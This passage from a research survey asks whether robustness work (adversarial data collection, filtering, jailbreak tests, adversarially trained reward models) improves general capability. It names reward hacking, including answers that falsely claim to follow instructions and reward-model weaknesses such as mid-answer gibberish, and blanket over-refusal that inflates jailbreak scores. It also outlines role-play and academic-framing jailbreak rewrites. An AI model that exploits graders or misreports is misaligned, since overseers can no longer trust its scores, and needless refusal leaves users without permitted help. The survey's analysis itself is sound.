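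The later rounds were partly tailored to RoBERTa. XLNet did better than RoBERTa on them, scoring 50.7% and 48.3%, although it did worse on the first round.

Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Dynabench*, introduced an open web platform for adversarial data collection, starting with four language tasks. They argued for tests that change as models improve, because models were quickly reaching high scores on fixed tests but still failing on simple challenge examples.

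### Training on the harder data

According to Nie and colleagues, training on Adversarial NLI set records on two ordinary inference tests. RoBERTa reached 92.9% on SNLI, where the previous record was 91.6%, and 91.0% on MNLI, compared with 90.2% in RoBERTa's original paper. But their own RoBERTa, trained only on SNLI and MNLI, already scored 92.6% and 90.8%. The adversarial data therefore added at most 0.3 points, and most of the improvement over earlier results was present without it.

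Nie and colleagues also compared training sets of equal size by replacing some of the ordinary data with adversarial data. In one comparison, accuracy went from 92.5% to 92.3% on SNLI and from 89.8% to 90.3% on the main MNLI test. In the other, no accuracy changed by more than 0.1 points. They take this as evidence that adversarial data are more efficient, but on ordinary tests the two kinds of training set performed about equally well.

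The gains were much larger on some weaknesses. On a test of numerical reasoning, training on adversarial data raised RoBERTa's accuracy from 62.1% to 80.6%. The new data contained many numerical examples because writers had often used numbers and dates to fool the models (in 38% of a first-round sample). Accuracy barely changed on tests of negation and misleading word overlap.

Le Bras and colleagues tested filtered data in a similar way. They trained RoBERTa on the third of SNLI that AFLite kept, and compared it with a random third and with the full data set. The table shows accuracy on HANS, in which sentences share most of their words but the first does not imply the second:

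| Training data | Examples | Shared words | Shared phrase | Shared grammatical unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of SNLI | 550,000 | 88.4% | 28.2% | 21.7% |
| Random third | 182,000 | 56.6% | 19.6% | 13.8% |
| Filtered third | 182,000 | 94.1% | 46.3% | 38.5% |

On HANS, training on the third of the data that AFLite kept worked better than training on all of it. But HANS targets the kind of shortcut that AFLite is meant to remove, and on most other outside tests the two scores were within three points of each other.

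Filtering did not compensate for lost data in image recognition. An EfficientNet-B7 trained on a filtered 40% of ImageNet scored 10.4% on ImageNet-A, compared with 8.5% when trained on a random 40% and 20.6% when trained on the full data set.

### A randomised comparison

In most of these experiments, the adversarial and ordinary data came from different writers or different texts. *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering* (Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues, 2021) removed these differences by randomly assigning writers to three groups and giving every group the same Wikipedia passages. One group wrote questions to fool the model BERT, another wrote questions to fool the model ELECTRA, and the third wrote questions without seeing any model. All three groups received the same base pay, but the first two also earned a bonus for every question that fooled the model.

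For the BERT group, Kaushik and colleagues built three training sets of about 11,300 questions each. The first contained only questions that had fooled BERT, the second a random selection by the same writers, and the third ordinary questions about the same passages. They fine-tuned several models on each set. These are the percentages of answers from RoBERTa that matched the correct answer exactly:

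| Test | Questions that fooled BERT | Random questions by the same writers | Ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Adversarially built* | | | |
| Earlier questions written to fool BERT | 30.2 | 31.3 | 20.0 |
| DROP | 34.1 | 38.1 | 24.4 |
| *Other tests* | | | |
| SQuAD | 60.0 | 65.4 | 66.4 |
| BioASQ (biomedicine) | 35.6 | 40.4 | 41.3 |
| TriviaQA | 37.0 | 43.3 | 47.0 |
| NewsQA | 33.8 | 39.5 | 44.0 |
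| SearchQA | 15.3 | 17.0 | 24.9 |

Training on the adversarial questions improved results on adversarial tests and usually worsened them elsewhere. When Kaushik and colleagues fine-tuned BERT itself, ordinary questions gave significantly better results than adversarial ones on 9 of 12 outside data sets. Adding the adversarial questions to 23,100 existing ones, instead of training on them alone, reduced the harm but did not always remove it.

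In every test in the table, training on the questions that fooled BERT gave worse results than training on a random selection of questions that the same people wrote to be hard.

The writers' incentives probably explain much of this. BERT seems to have been good at questions about dates and people, so writers who wanted the bonus avoided them. In one sample, 148 questions in the ordinary set began with "when", compared with 50 in the set that fooled BERT. A model trained on the second set therefore has fewer examples of question types that are common in ordinary tests.

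### Twenty rounds on ten passages

In *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021) suspected that researchers had stopped collecting data too soon. They used only ten passages to make many rounds feasible. Over 20 rounds, separate groups of writers produced statements for an NLI task in three ways: without a model, against a fixed model, and against a model retrained after every round. Each group wrote 11,000 statements, of which about 7,000 passed a check by other people.

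Researchers then wrote about 1,000 test statements on the same passages without trying to fool any model. Ordinary data gave the highest accuracy for the first four rounds but the lowest by round 20. By then, the model trained on data from the last method scored 84.4% and made 26% fewer errors than the model trained on ordinary data, which implies that the latter scored about 79%. Training on data written against the unchanging model gave a score between these two, and people scored 93.2%.

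Each adversarial example cost about twice as much to collect, so this was not an equal-cost comparison. But accuracy with ordinary data had levelled off early, so doubling the amount would probably not have closed the gap. The benefit also carried over to a different model, ALBERT, which scored 83.1% with ordinary data and 85.8% with data written against the updated model.

However, the benefit did not extend to new text. On HANS and part of MNLI, all three kinds of data gave about the same accuracy, no better than before the extra training.

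### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of test data. Wallace and colleagues found their gain on the passages their writers had used, while Kaushik and colleagues found worse performance on data sets from other sources. When Wallace and colleagues also tested on other sources, the gain disappeared. Both studies therefore give little reason to expect a general improvement.

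Kaushik and colleagues also had far fewer examples per passage, with about three questions in the BERT sets compared with about 700 statements for Wallace and colleagues. After hundreds of attempts at the same passage, writers without a model are likely to repeat themselves, while having to fool a model pushes them to find something new. The adversarial statements did use more varied words and more complex sentences. Repetition is hardly a problem with only three questions per passage, and the unusual mix of question types may matter more.

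Retraining the model helps because it removes the reward for repeating a trick. In the randomised study, the model stayed the same, so writers could keep using tricks that worked. But this can't be the whole explanation, since after 20 rounds even the unchanging model had led to better data than no model.

Adversarial NLI also avoided some of the harm from adversarial data by mixing its examples with hundreds of thousands of ordinary ones. RoBERTa scored 83.5% on SNLI when trained on the adversarial data alone, compared with 92.6% when trained on the mixture. The Adversarial NLI training set also kept statements that failed to fool the model, which may have made the mix of examples less distorted.

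The studies also used different tasks, and nobody has varied all these factors in one experiment. Adversarial data gave at most a very small gain on ordinary tests from other sources, which is the important result for spillover.

### Hard benchmarks and the direction of research

Adversarial data could also improve AI even if no one trains on them. A hard test shows developers where their models fail, and a published score gives them a reason to fix those failures. *Dynatask* (2022) describes benchmarks as one of the most fruitful ways to make progress in language processing, and says that researchers create a new one whenever models master the old one.

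A prominent example is *Humanity's Last Exam*, a set of 2,500 questions on specialised subjects, from ancient inscriptions to bird anatomy, by the nonprofit Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI. According to Neuroscience News' *Humanity’s Last Exam*, its makers used a form of adversarial filtering, removing questions that a model answered correctly during testing. The best score in the original January 2025 paper was 8%. By February 2026 the best score was 48.4%, according to Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam*, which puts human experts at around 90% in their own fields.

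A benchmark's scores can rise for reasons other than the benchmark itself. Models improved on many other tests over the same period, and better general methods would have raised this score even if nobody had worked towards it. The exam's makers wrote early on that models could plausibly pass 50% by the end of 2025, given how fast AI was developing. Similarly, BERT succeeded on SWAG after being pretrained on books and Wikipedia, not on video captions. To show that a benchmark caused progress, researchers would need evidence that developers changed their methods because of it, or that models improved more on the skills it tests than on comparable ones.

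Filtering also makes the first scores artificially low. Suppose two models each answer 30% of a pool of questions correctly, independently of each other. Removing every question that the first model gets right lowers its score to zero, but the second model still scores 30%. A newer model can therefore score higher without being more capable. Real models share many weaknesses, as HellaSwag showed, so the effect is usually smaller.

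### Failed examples in reinforcement learning

Developers now also select examples by difficulty when they train language models to reason. A common method is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to the same problem, and each gets a reward *r*, such as 1 if it is correct and 0 if not. Training then makes answers with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely, in proportion to

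$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{std}(r)}$$

With two correct answers out of eight, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct answer gets a value of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all eight answers are wrong or all eight are correct, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing.

*Hard Examples Are All You Need* (2025) compares ways to choose training problems for GRPO on a limited budget. The largest gains, up to 47%, came from the problems that the starting model solved least often, while easy problems brought little improvement. The paper attributes this to GRPO's need for varied outcomes, which easy problems do not provide.

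GRPO also learns little from problems that are too hard. If a model solves a problem 5% of the time, a group of eight answers has only a one-in-three chance of including a correct one. In a simulation in *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (2026), GRPO reached 99.1% accuracy on easy problems but stayed at 0.0% on hard ones. Giving the model worked reasoning as a hint solved this, even though only 7.4 hinted answers per run, on average, passed the check and entered training. Keeping only the problems a model always fails would therefore be a bad way to choose problems for GRPO, much as WinoGrande's filtered questions were not enough to train RoBERTa.

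Selecting hard problems resembles adversarial filtering but probably did not come from it. *Hard Examples Are All You Need* explains its results by how GRPO computes its updates, and that explanation does not depend on robustness research. Active learning, which chooses the examples a model is most uncertain about, is also an older precedent. Wallace and colleagues describe it as closely related to their own method and cite work on it from 1994. Adversarial data collection more plausibly came from robustness research. Nie and colleagues say they drew on contests in which some teams build systems and others try to break them, and on earlier work to make filters for offensive dialogue more robust.

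## Correlations between robustness scores and general capability

Another way to look for a link between robustness and capability is to compare many finished models' scores on both. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart et al., 2024), named for the practice of presenting capability gains as safety progress, made this comparison for a wide range of safety benchmarks. Some robustness scores correlated strongly with capability, and others did not. These results help in judging benchmarks, but they are weak evidence about whether robustness techniques improve capability, because greater capability may instead improve robustness.

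### A single score for capability

For language models, the method has five steps:

1. Run 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, such as MMLU (exam questions in many subjects), and put the scores in a table with one row per model and one column per benchmark.
2. Rescale each column to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1.
3. Find the first principal component, which is the weighted sum of the columns that varies most between models.
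4. Use this weighted sum as each model's capability score.
5. Rank the models by capability and by a safety benchmark, and compute the correlation between the two rankings.

The capability scores ran from −7.56, for a Qwen model with half a billion parameters, to 4.85 for Mixtral 8x22B. The first component accounted for 70.8% of the variance among chat models. That figure mostly restates how far the benchmarks agree with each other. If *b* benchmarks all had the same correlation *r* with one another, the first component's share would be

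$$\frac{1+(b-1)\,r}{b}$$

The average correlation between the capability benchmarks was 67.5%, and with 12 benchmarks this formula gives 70%.

Step 5 uses Spearman's rank correlation. With *n* models and no ties, and with $d_i$ as the difference between model *i*'s two ranks, it is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

If four models rank the same on both lists except that the top two are swapped, ρ is 1 − 12/60 = 0.8, which Ren and colleagues write as 80%. They count correlations below 40% as low.

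The 12 capability benchmarks include HellaSwag and WinoGrande, both made with adversarial filtering. Researchers designed these two tests around the failures of one generation of models, and by the next generation the tests had become ordinary measures of capability.

For image classifiers, the capability score is simply ImageNet accuracy.

### Which robustness tests track capability

Several of the language tests use jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model comply with a request it would normally refuse. In the table, a positive correlation means that more capable models are more robust:

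| Test | What counts as success | Correlation with capability | Correlation with training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial NLI | Correct answer | 81.5% | 86.1% |
| AdvGLUE | Correct answer | 65.5% | 69.2% |
| AdvGLUE++ (stronger attacks) | Correct answer | 45.8% | 48.5% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | No harmful answer | −31.4% | −15.2% |
| Jailbreaks written by a language model | No harmful answer | −42.8% | −22.5% |
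| Automated suffix attacks | No harmful answer | −28.4% | −9.2% |
| ImageNet-A | Correct answer | 97.9% | not reported |
| PGD on ImageNet, ε = 8/255 | Correct answer | −41.8% | not reported |

AdvGLUE seems to measure much the same thing as the ordinary GLUE tasks it is based on, which correlated 61.7% with capability. Its attacks targeted BERT and RoBERTa, and later models may handle the altered text simply because they are better at language.

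Ren and colleagues suggest that scores on fixed sets of adversarial examples are more likely to correlate with capability than scores under dynamic attacks. This fits the vision results, since PGD generates new examples for each network, but it fits the language results less well, because the jailbreaks in these tests were also fixed texts, transferred from one model to another. A simpler difference is that Adversarial NLI and AdvGLUE reward correct answers, which take ability, while a model can pass a jailbreak test by refusing.

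A weak model can even pass because it is incapable of doing harm. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) gives the example of weapon designs, which GPT-2 cannot produce. The results for base models, which are pretrained but not tuned for chat, also suggest that this inability affects scores. Among base models, the correlation was −79.2% for human-written jailbreaks and −61.5% for suffix attacks, but it was also −65.5% for harmful requests with no attack, compared with −18.2% among chat models. Much of the negative correlation among base models therefore probably has nothing to do with resisting attacks.

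The −41.8% correlation for PGD may not be an effect of capability. Ren and colleagues report 63 adversarially trained networks, though their appendix lists 64. Of those 64, 52 are versions of just four ResNet architectures from Salman and colleagues' transfer experiments, nearly all trained with different perturbation sizes. The familiar trade-off between robustness and clean accuracy would by itself produce a negative correlation among these networks.

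The language results are also imprecise. By a standard approximation, a correlation of −31.4% across 26 models has a 95% interval from about −63% to +8%, and Adversarial NLI's 81.5% has one from about 63% to 91%. These intervals are probably too narrow, because they treat the models as independent and eight of the 26 belong to the Qwen 1.5 family. The positive correlation for Adversarial NLI is well established for these models, but it is unclear whether more capable chat models were really easier to jailbreak.

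### Two measures of calibration

For calibration, the result depends on the measure. The Brier score is the average squared difference between a model's stated probabilities and the actual outcomes. Ren and colleagues compared it with root-mean-square (RMS) calibration error, introduced earlier. Here they used accuracy on the same data set in place of the capability score, and a positive correlation means that more accurate models look better calibrated:

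| Measure | Chat models, MMLU | Image classifiers, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 95.5% | 98.5% |
| RMS calibration error | 20.1% | 15.2% |

The reason is that the Brier score contains accuracy. Take the version that scores only the model's top answer, and let *a*(*c*) be the share of answers given with confidence *c* that are correct. The score then splits into two parts:

$$\text{Brier} = \mathbb{E}\big[(a(c)-c)^2\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[a(c)\,(1-a(c))\big]$$

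The first part of the Brier score is the square of the RMS calibration error. The second, called refinement, shrinks towards zero as accuracy approaches 100%. Suppose one model is always 60% confident and is right 60% of the time. It is perfectly calibrated, and its Brier score is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. Another is always 80% confident and is right 90% of the time. Its calibration is worse, but its Brier score is better because it is lower, at 0.01 + 0.09 = 0.10.

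RMS calibration error can also correlate with accuracy. On PIQA, a test of physical common sense, the correlation for chat models was 47.9%, above Ren and colleagues' cutoff for a low correlation. It fell to −7.0% after they tuned the temperature, a single number that makes all of a model's predictions more or less confident.

In the augmentation results discussed earlier, PixMix's calibration improvements do not simply reflect higher accuracy, because the paper measured calibration by RMS error. Hendrycks and Dietterich's second score does something similar for corruption robustness by counting only the extra errors that corruption causes. Ren and colleagues complain that later research moved away from such measures.

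### The direction of cause

These correlations show whether more capable models are also more robust, not whether robustness techniques improve capability. Training compute is a likely common cause of capability and robustness. Among base models, its correlation with the capability score was 96.5%. A larger training run can improve a model's grasp of language, and therefore its score on Adversarial NLI, without any robustness technique.

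The correlation between robustness and capability scores doesn't show how much robustness techniques improve capability. If no developer uses any robustness technique and larger models do better at everything, the correlation is 100%, but there is no spillover. If every developer then adopts a robustness technique that raises every model's capability score by the same amount, there is a lot of spillover, but the models keep their ranks, so the correlation stays the same.

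A negative correlation does not rule out spillover either. Many of the ResNets used for the PGD result were better starting points for other image tasks than ordinary networks, a benefit that ImageNet accuracy alone does not measure.

The correlations are more useful for judging claims of progress on robustness. A team that reports a higher score on ImageNet-A may just have built a better classifier. Ren and colleagues recommend that researchers report how new safety benchmarks correlate with capability, and that they concentrate on problems that will remain as models grow. They cite the papers on AugMix, PixMix and DeepAugment as examples of work that improved robustness without necessarily raising general capability. Dan Hendrycks led all three and also supplied the idea for "Safetywashing". The description is fair with respect to general capability, though each method raised clean ImageNet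 accuracy a little in some settings.

### Results for newer models

The chat models in this study all had open weights and date from 2023 and 2024. When Ren and colleagues added GPT-4o to their capability ranking, it ranked clearly above all of these models, and today's leading systems are far stronger than GPT-4o.

A single factor still accounts for much of the difference between language models. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) applied factor analysis, a method related to principal component analysis, to 156 models' scores on ten benchmarks and found that one factor explained 75% of the variance.

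The weak link between capability and resistance to jailbreaks also appears in newer models, but with the opposite sign. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, measured capability by MMLU and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and safety by responses to 50 forbidden prompts under three published jailbreaks. The correlation was 0.08 across 21 models from 2024 and 2025, and 0.34 across an expanded set of 41. The difference between the two figures could be chance. The paper also shows how unreliable small samples can be. Two of its safety scores had a correlation of −0.64 across seven models, which looked like a trade-off, but +0.02 across 18. A quarter of random sets of seven drawn from those 18 gave a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction.

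The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) compared GPQA scores with resistance to attacks from a public competition and found an R² of 0.097, a correlation of about 0.31 in magnitude. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), the paper on that competition, reports that more capable models were somewhat less vulnerable overall, but that vulnerability could differ greatly between models of similar capability. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) also reports only a weak correlation, from a later competition with 13 models. By contrast, *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) mentions preliminary evidence from some tests of AI agents that more capable models can be more vulnerable.

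The UK AI Security Institute attributes the strength of a model's safeguards mostly to the effort its developer puts into them. The results in "Safety, or Just Capability?" are consistent with this, since models from different developers differed considerably in jailbreak safety even when their capability scores were similar. If effort is the main cause, developers have to work on jailbreak robustness separately from capability. These comparisons don't show whether that work also improves ordinary performance.

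Jailbreak scores may also reflect how readily a model refuses. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) analysed 134 models with complete scores on eight safety benchmarks. One factor explained only 47% of the variance, and they needed three to describe the results well. One of the three, which they call refusal strictness, included HarmBench, the source of the harmful requests in Ren and colleagues' jailbreak tests. Models that did well on HarmBench tended to do badly on a test of answering harmless requests that look harmful. A developer could therefore raise a model's HarmBench score by making it more cautious about everything, which would make it less useful.

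### Robustness and model size

Comparing models of different sizes from one family removes many of the differences between developers. Researchers at FAR.AI, an AI safety organisation, did this with the Pythia and Qwen2.5 families in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024). They fine-tuned Pythia models with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters on six classification tasks and then attacked them, counting an attack as successful only if the model had classified the example correctly beforehand. This separates robustness from ordinary accuracy better than AdvGLUE's score does.

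Size alone did not reliably make models more robust. On film reviews, the attack's success rate was almost 100% against the smallest Pythia model and under 20% against the largest. On spam detection, however, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to attack than one with 124 million, and on a task that compares the lengths of two words, size made no apparent difference. Each larger Qwen2.5 chat model resisted harmful requests better than the one before, probably because these models had also had safety training.

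Results also depend on the attacker. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) found that increasing model size protected against some kinds of attack much more than others. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik et al., 2025) found that when one language model attacks another, its success drops sharply once the target is more capable than the attacker. A model can therefore become less robust over time without changing, because attackers gain access to more capable models.

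Adversarial training had a much more consistent effect than model size. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack's success rate from over 90% to under 20%. Larger models needed fewer rounds but more computation to reach a given level of robustness. They were also more robust when the attack text appeared in a slightly different place.

Howe and colleagues also report that performance on unattacked examples usually stayed the same or improved during adversarial training, which is more direct evidence about spillover than any correlation across models. However, the improvement could have come from extra training on the ordinary examples included in every round rather than from the attacks. The tasks were also narrow ones such as spam detection, so an improvement on them is not a gain in general capability.

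## What published training recipes show

Developers' technical reports provide most of the evidence about which robustness-derived techniques leading systems use. They often state the optimizer and its settings, and a published algorithm can show exactly what each training step computes. Released checkpoints (saved copies of a trained model's weights) are more limited evidence, because they prove that someone trained a model in a particular way but not that anyone put it into a product. There is little evidence about closed models such as Claude, GPT and Gemini, whose developers publish many test results but few details of training.

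By these standards, some leading systems from around 2020 used methods from robustness research. Recent open-weight language models seem to use ordinary optimizers in pretraining. The closest things to adversarial training appear in post-training, the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that follow pretraining.

### Adoption around 2020

Google released both standard EfficientNet checkpoints and ones trained with AdvProp, which adds adversarially altered copies of each image to the training data. Microsoft fine-tuned its largest DeBERTa model with perturbed embeddings, and in January 2021 the model's entry took first place on the SuperGLUE leaderboard, slightly above the benchmark's estimate of human performance. DeepMind used SAM to train the most accurate of its NFNets, a 2021 family of image classifiers, and Google released vision transformers trained with SAM.

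These systems were among the best of their time, so the techniques met the adoption condition then. It is harder to establish what the techniques contributed, especially for DeBERTa, which also had a new architecture. The evidence that SAM helped is stronger, because it had performed better in equal-budget comparisons on image classifiers. But leading developers now build general-purpose models, which they train differently.

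### Optimizers in open-weight language models

Watts and colleagues describe plain AdamW as the standard pretraining recipe for OLMo 2, OLMo 3 and Meta's LLaMA 3, with settings chosen to minimize the pretraining loss. Singh and colleagues wrote in 2025 that language researchers had made little use of SAM and similar methods. The main exception they name is fine-tuning, where the weights move only a short distance anyway.

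Some developers have since replaced AdamW, but not with SAM. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The larger one has 1.6 trillion parameters, of which it uses 49 billion for any one token. DeepSeek trained most of the weights with Muon, a newer optimizer. For a weight matrix *W*, each Muon step is

$$G_t = \nabla L_t(W_{t-1}), \qquad M_t = \mu M_{t-1} + G_t$$

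$$W_t = (1-\eta\lambda)\,W_{t-1} - \eta\,O_t$$

Here *M* is a running total of recent gradients, μ is 0.95, η is the learning rate and λ is the weight decay, set to 0.1. A raw update usually changes a layer strongly in a few directions and weakly in the others. Muon evens these out, and $O_t$ is the evened-out and rescaled version of $\mu M_t + G_t$.

The first formula rules out SAM for these weights because it uses the gradient at the current weights $W_{t-1}$, whereas SAM would use the gradient at weights shifted in a direction that increases the loss. The formula does not rule out adversarial or random perturbations of the embeddings, because those would change the loss $L_t$, not the optimizer. DeepSeek's account of its pretraining setup does not mention such perturbations, but it leaves some details to the report on the previous model, DeepSeek-V3. For DeepSeek-V4, SAM therefore counts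 as "not used" for most weights, and embedding perturbations count as "not mentioned."

The Chinese company Moonshot AI also trained Kimi K2 with a version of Muon. The published algorithm takes one gradient per step, then shrinks certain weights if attention scores grow too large. *Kimi K2.5* (2026) describes a successor made by pretraining K2 further on about 15 trillion tokens of text and images. The abstract of *Kimi K3* (2026), on a later model with 2.8 trillion parameters, mentions "refined training and data recipes" but no optimizer.

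| Model | Optimizer | SAM in pretraining | Work on the pretraining data |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 | AdamW | Not used | More text on science, mathematics and technology |
| DeepSeek-V4 | Muon for most weights, AdamW for the rest | Not used for most weights | Removal of mass-produced and templated web pages |
| Kimi K2 | A version of Muon | Not used | Rephrasing of high-quality text |
| Kimi K3 | Not mentioned in the abstract | Not mentioned in the abstract | Refined, without details in the abstract |

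Weight decay is the only regularizer that these recipes clearly still use. DeepSeek and Moonshot both applied it to the weights they trained with Muon. Weight decay long predates research on adversarial examples.

The developers do not attribute their progress to robustness either. *Olmo 3* (2025) attributes the model's gains over OLMo 2 in science, mathematics and programming largely to the additional technical text. *Kimi K3* reports that architectural changes and new training and data recipes together made scaling about 2.5 times as efficient as it was for Kimi K2.

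DeepSeek's data filter also differs from adversarial filtering. It removes machine-generated and templated pages to reduce the risk of model collapse, in which models deteriorate from training on other models' output. AFLite removes examples that simple classifiers predict too easily. The two may sometimes discard the same text, since templates are predictable, but DeepSeek's stated concern is the text's origin and quality.

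Adversarially built data are well established in testing. DeepSeek evaluated its models before post-training on three such datasets, HellaSwag, WinoGrande and DROP, and the larger model scored 88.0, 81.5 and 88.7 respectively. DeepSeek lists them under language understanding and reasoning and has no separate category for robustness.

### Adversarially trained reward models

Post-training gives developers a more immediate reason to care about robustness. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict which one they prefer. For a prompt *x*, a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$, the usual loss is

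$$-\log \sigma\big(R(x,y_w) - R(x,y_l)\big)$$

where *R* is the reward model's score and σ converts the difference into a probability. The language model then trains to produce answers with high scores.

This second stage works much like an attack because it favours any answer that gets a high score, including answers that the reward model overrates and people would dislike. Researchers call this reward hacking. Developers of an image classifier can ignore adversarial examples if they expect no attacker, but that isn't an option here because ordinary training searches for the reward model's mistakes.

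Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, developed a method called Adv-RM that finds such mistakes in advance. It uses the reward model under attack, $R_1$, and a second one, $R_2$:

1. Train a language model by reinforcement learning to write answers that $R_1$ scores highly and $R_2$ scores very low.
2. Keep the answers that $R_1$ rates above the starting model's average for the prompt and on which the two reward models disagree unusually strongly.
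3. Pair each of these with an ordinary answer of above-average score, and label the ordinary one as preferred.
4. Add about 1,000 such pairs to the original human comparisons and retrain the reward model from scratch.
5. Attack the new reward model and repeat. After two rounds, the attack no longer worked.

As long as $R_1$ is above the threshold, the attacking model's reward is

$$R_1(x,y) - \lambda R_2(x,y)$$

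With λ = 10, an answer that gets 1 from $R_1$ and −1 from $R_2$ earns 11, while one that gets 2 from both earns −18. The weighting matters because one reward model can rate an answer very good while another rates it only fairly good. When Bukharin and colleagues weighted the two equally, the attack's success rate in a simulated setting fell from 93% to 16%.

Disagreement is a useful warning only when it is large. In the simulated setting, where a stronger reward model replaced human judgement, disagreement had almost no correlation with quality among ordinary answers (−0.05), but the correlation was −0.70 among answers from the attack. The older remedy of penalizing disagreement throughout RLHF may therefore add noise.

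The attack also worked on three leading reward models of the time. An attack counted as successful if the reward model preferred the adversarial answer and human judges preferred the ordinary one. The comparison attacks replaced words with synonyms or simply trained a language model against the reward model for too long:

| Reward model | Synonyms | Overlong training | Adv-RM | A weakness it found |
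|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 27 billion parameters | 20% | 20% | 100% | Answers that repeat the prompt |
| Llama-Nemotron, 70 billion | 13% | 24% | 83% | Gibberish in the middle of a long answer |
| Nemotron-4, 340 billion | 18% | 18% | 79% | Answers without punctuation |

Each figure rests on only 50 answers, but the differences are large.

Bukharin and colleagues measured the effect on ordinary performance by training Llama 3.1 8B, a small Meta model, with either a conventional or an adversarially trained reward model. With real preference data, answers stayed better than the starting model's for two to three times as many training steps with the adversarially trained reward model as with the conventional one. In the simulated setting, however, peak performance during training improved only slightly.

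A developer can stop conventional training before quality starts to fall, so extra steps are valuable mainly if they lead to a better model, and here they seem to have led to a slightly better one. The added stability also has some practical value. Human evaluation is expensive and a small decline in quality is easy to miss, so a developer may misjudge when to stop, and the model's quality suffers less from that mistake with the robust reward model.

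The reward model also changed little on ordinary comparisons. Its accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test, rose from 83.3% to 84.0%. Accuracy improved on difficult conversations (61.2% to 64.0%) and reasoning (89.4% to 90.7%), but fell on easy conversations (97.2% to 96.1%) and very slightly on safety.

The whole procedure took 672 GPU-hours, compared with 224 for conventional RLHF. Most of the difference came from training the attacking model twice, at 192 GPU-hours each time. Running conventional RLHF for more steps to match the total would not help, since quality was already falling. Using the extra hours to train a larger reward model might help, so this is not an equal-compute comparison.

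RRM, which uses less compute and generates no attacks, was also a strong competitor. It adds pairs in which the rejected answer is off topic because it comes from a different prompt. Adv-RM was still considerably more stable, which suggests that searching for the reward model's weaknesses helped. Adv-RM performed best with about 1,000 adversarial pairs and worse with more, perhaps because the attacks resemble each other. The question-answering experiments with human writers had a similar problem.

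Adv-RM's origins in safety research are clearer than those of most techniques in this area. Bukharin and colleagues, most of them at NVIDIA, trace the idea of adversarial reward models to a 2016 paper on AI safety problems by Dario Amodei and co-authors, who proposed such models but did not build one. Adv-RM is a weak example of safety research improving standard performance in two respects, because it raises peak performance only slightly and has no documented use in a leading model.

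### Hardened graders and red-team prompts

Recent recipes address reward hacking in other ways. For tasks that a simple program cannot check, DeepSeek stopped using conventional reward models, which output a single number. Instead, the language model itself judges answers against written criteria, and reinforcement learning improves both its judging and its answers. *DeepSeek-V4* reports "highly robust scoring" and better performance from few human annotations, but its description of the method gives no figures for either.

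DeepSeek attributes the robustness to the model's own reasoning ability. If that is right, capability improved robustness rather than the reverse. The more robust grader may then have improved training, which would make the two effects hard to separate.

Moonshot also had Kimi K2 judge its own answers by comparing them in pairs. Some of the criteria were specifically meant to prevent reward hacking, and Moonshot kept updating the judge during training with results from tasks that have checkable answers. Moonshot separately checked for answers that falsely claimed to have followed an instruction. Updating the judge alongside the model it grades is similar to adversarial training, which recomputes its attacks as the network changes, but Moonshot's updates did not come from a search for answers that fool the judge.

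Moonshot used adversarial data collection in its safety training, with a language model instead of people writing the attacks. People wrote initial prompts on subjects such as violence and fraud, and the model repeatedly rewrote them as jailbreaks, for instance by presenting a request as role-play or academic discussion. The model under test answered, and a third model judged whether the attack had succeeded.

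Outside safety, Moonshot used a specially trained model to write instructions aimed at particular failures and unusual cases. It also built simulated software tools that sometimes failed or only partly succeeded, so that K2 would see such outcomes while learning to use tools. These examples could well improve ordinary performance, since real tools fail too.

The use of adversarial data in post-training is well documented for Kimi K2, a leading open-weight model, but its benefit to ordinary tasks is not. Kimi K2's benchmark scores cannot show how much it helped, because Moonshot also changed the architecture, data and optimizer. The best available measurement comes from the FAR.AI experiments described earlier, but they used narrow classification tasks, so their results may not apply to a general assistant.

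### Why developers pass over methods that work

The most obvious reason to leave out SAM is the extra computation. DeepSeek trained the larger V4 model on 33 trillion tokens. That took about 10²⁵ operations, by the usual estimate of six per active parameter per token. SAM's second gradient would have roughly doubled that.

A method that doubles the compute for every training step would have to bring a very large gain, since developers avoid much smaller increases. DeepSeek found that it could prevent sudden jumps in the training loss by using a slightly older copy of the weights to choose which parts of the network process each token. This added about 20% to training time, so DeepSeek wrote software that turns the method on only after a jump occurs and later turns it off. Doubling the compute per step would also cancel most of the 2.5-fold improvement in efficiency that Moonshot reports for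 Kimi K3.

The gain in pretraining is probably small, however. Large developers try not to repeat text, so there is little overfitting for regularizers to reduce, and SAM often did worse than AdamW in the language experiments described earlier.

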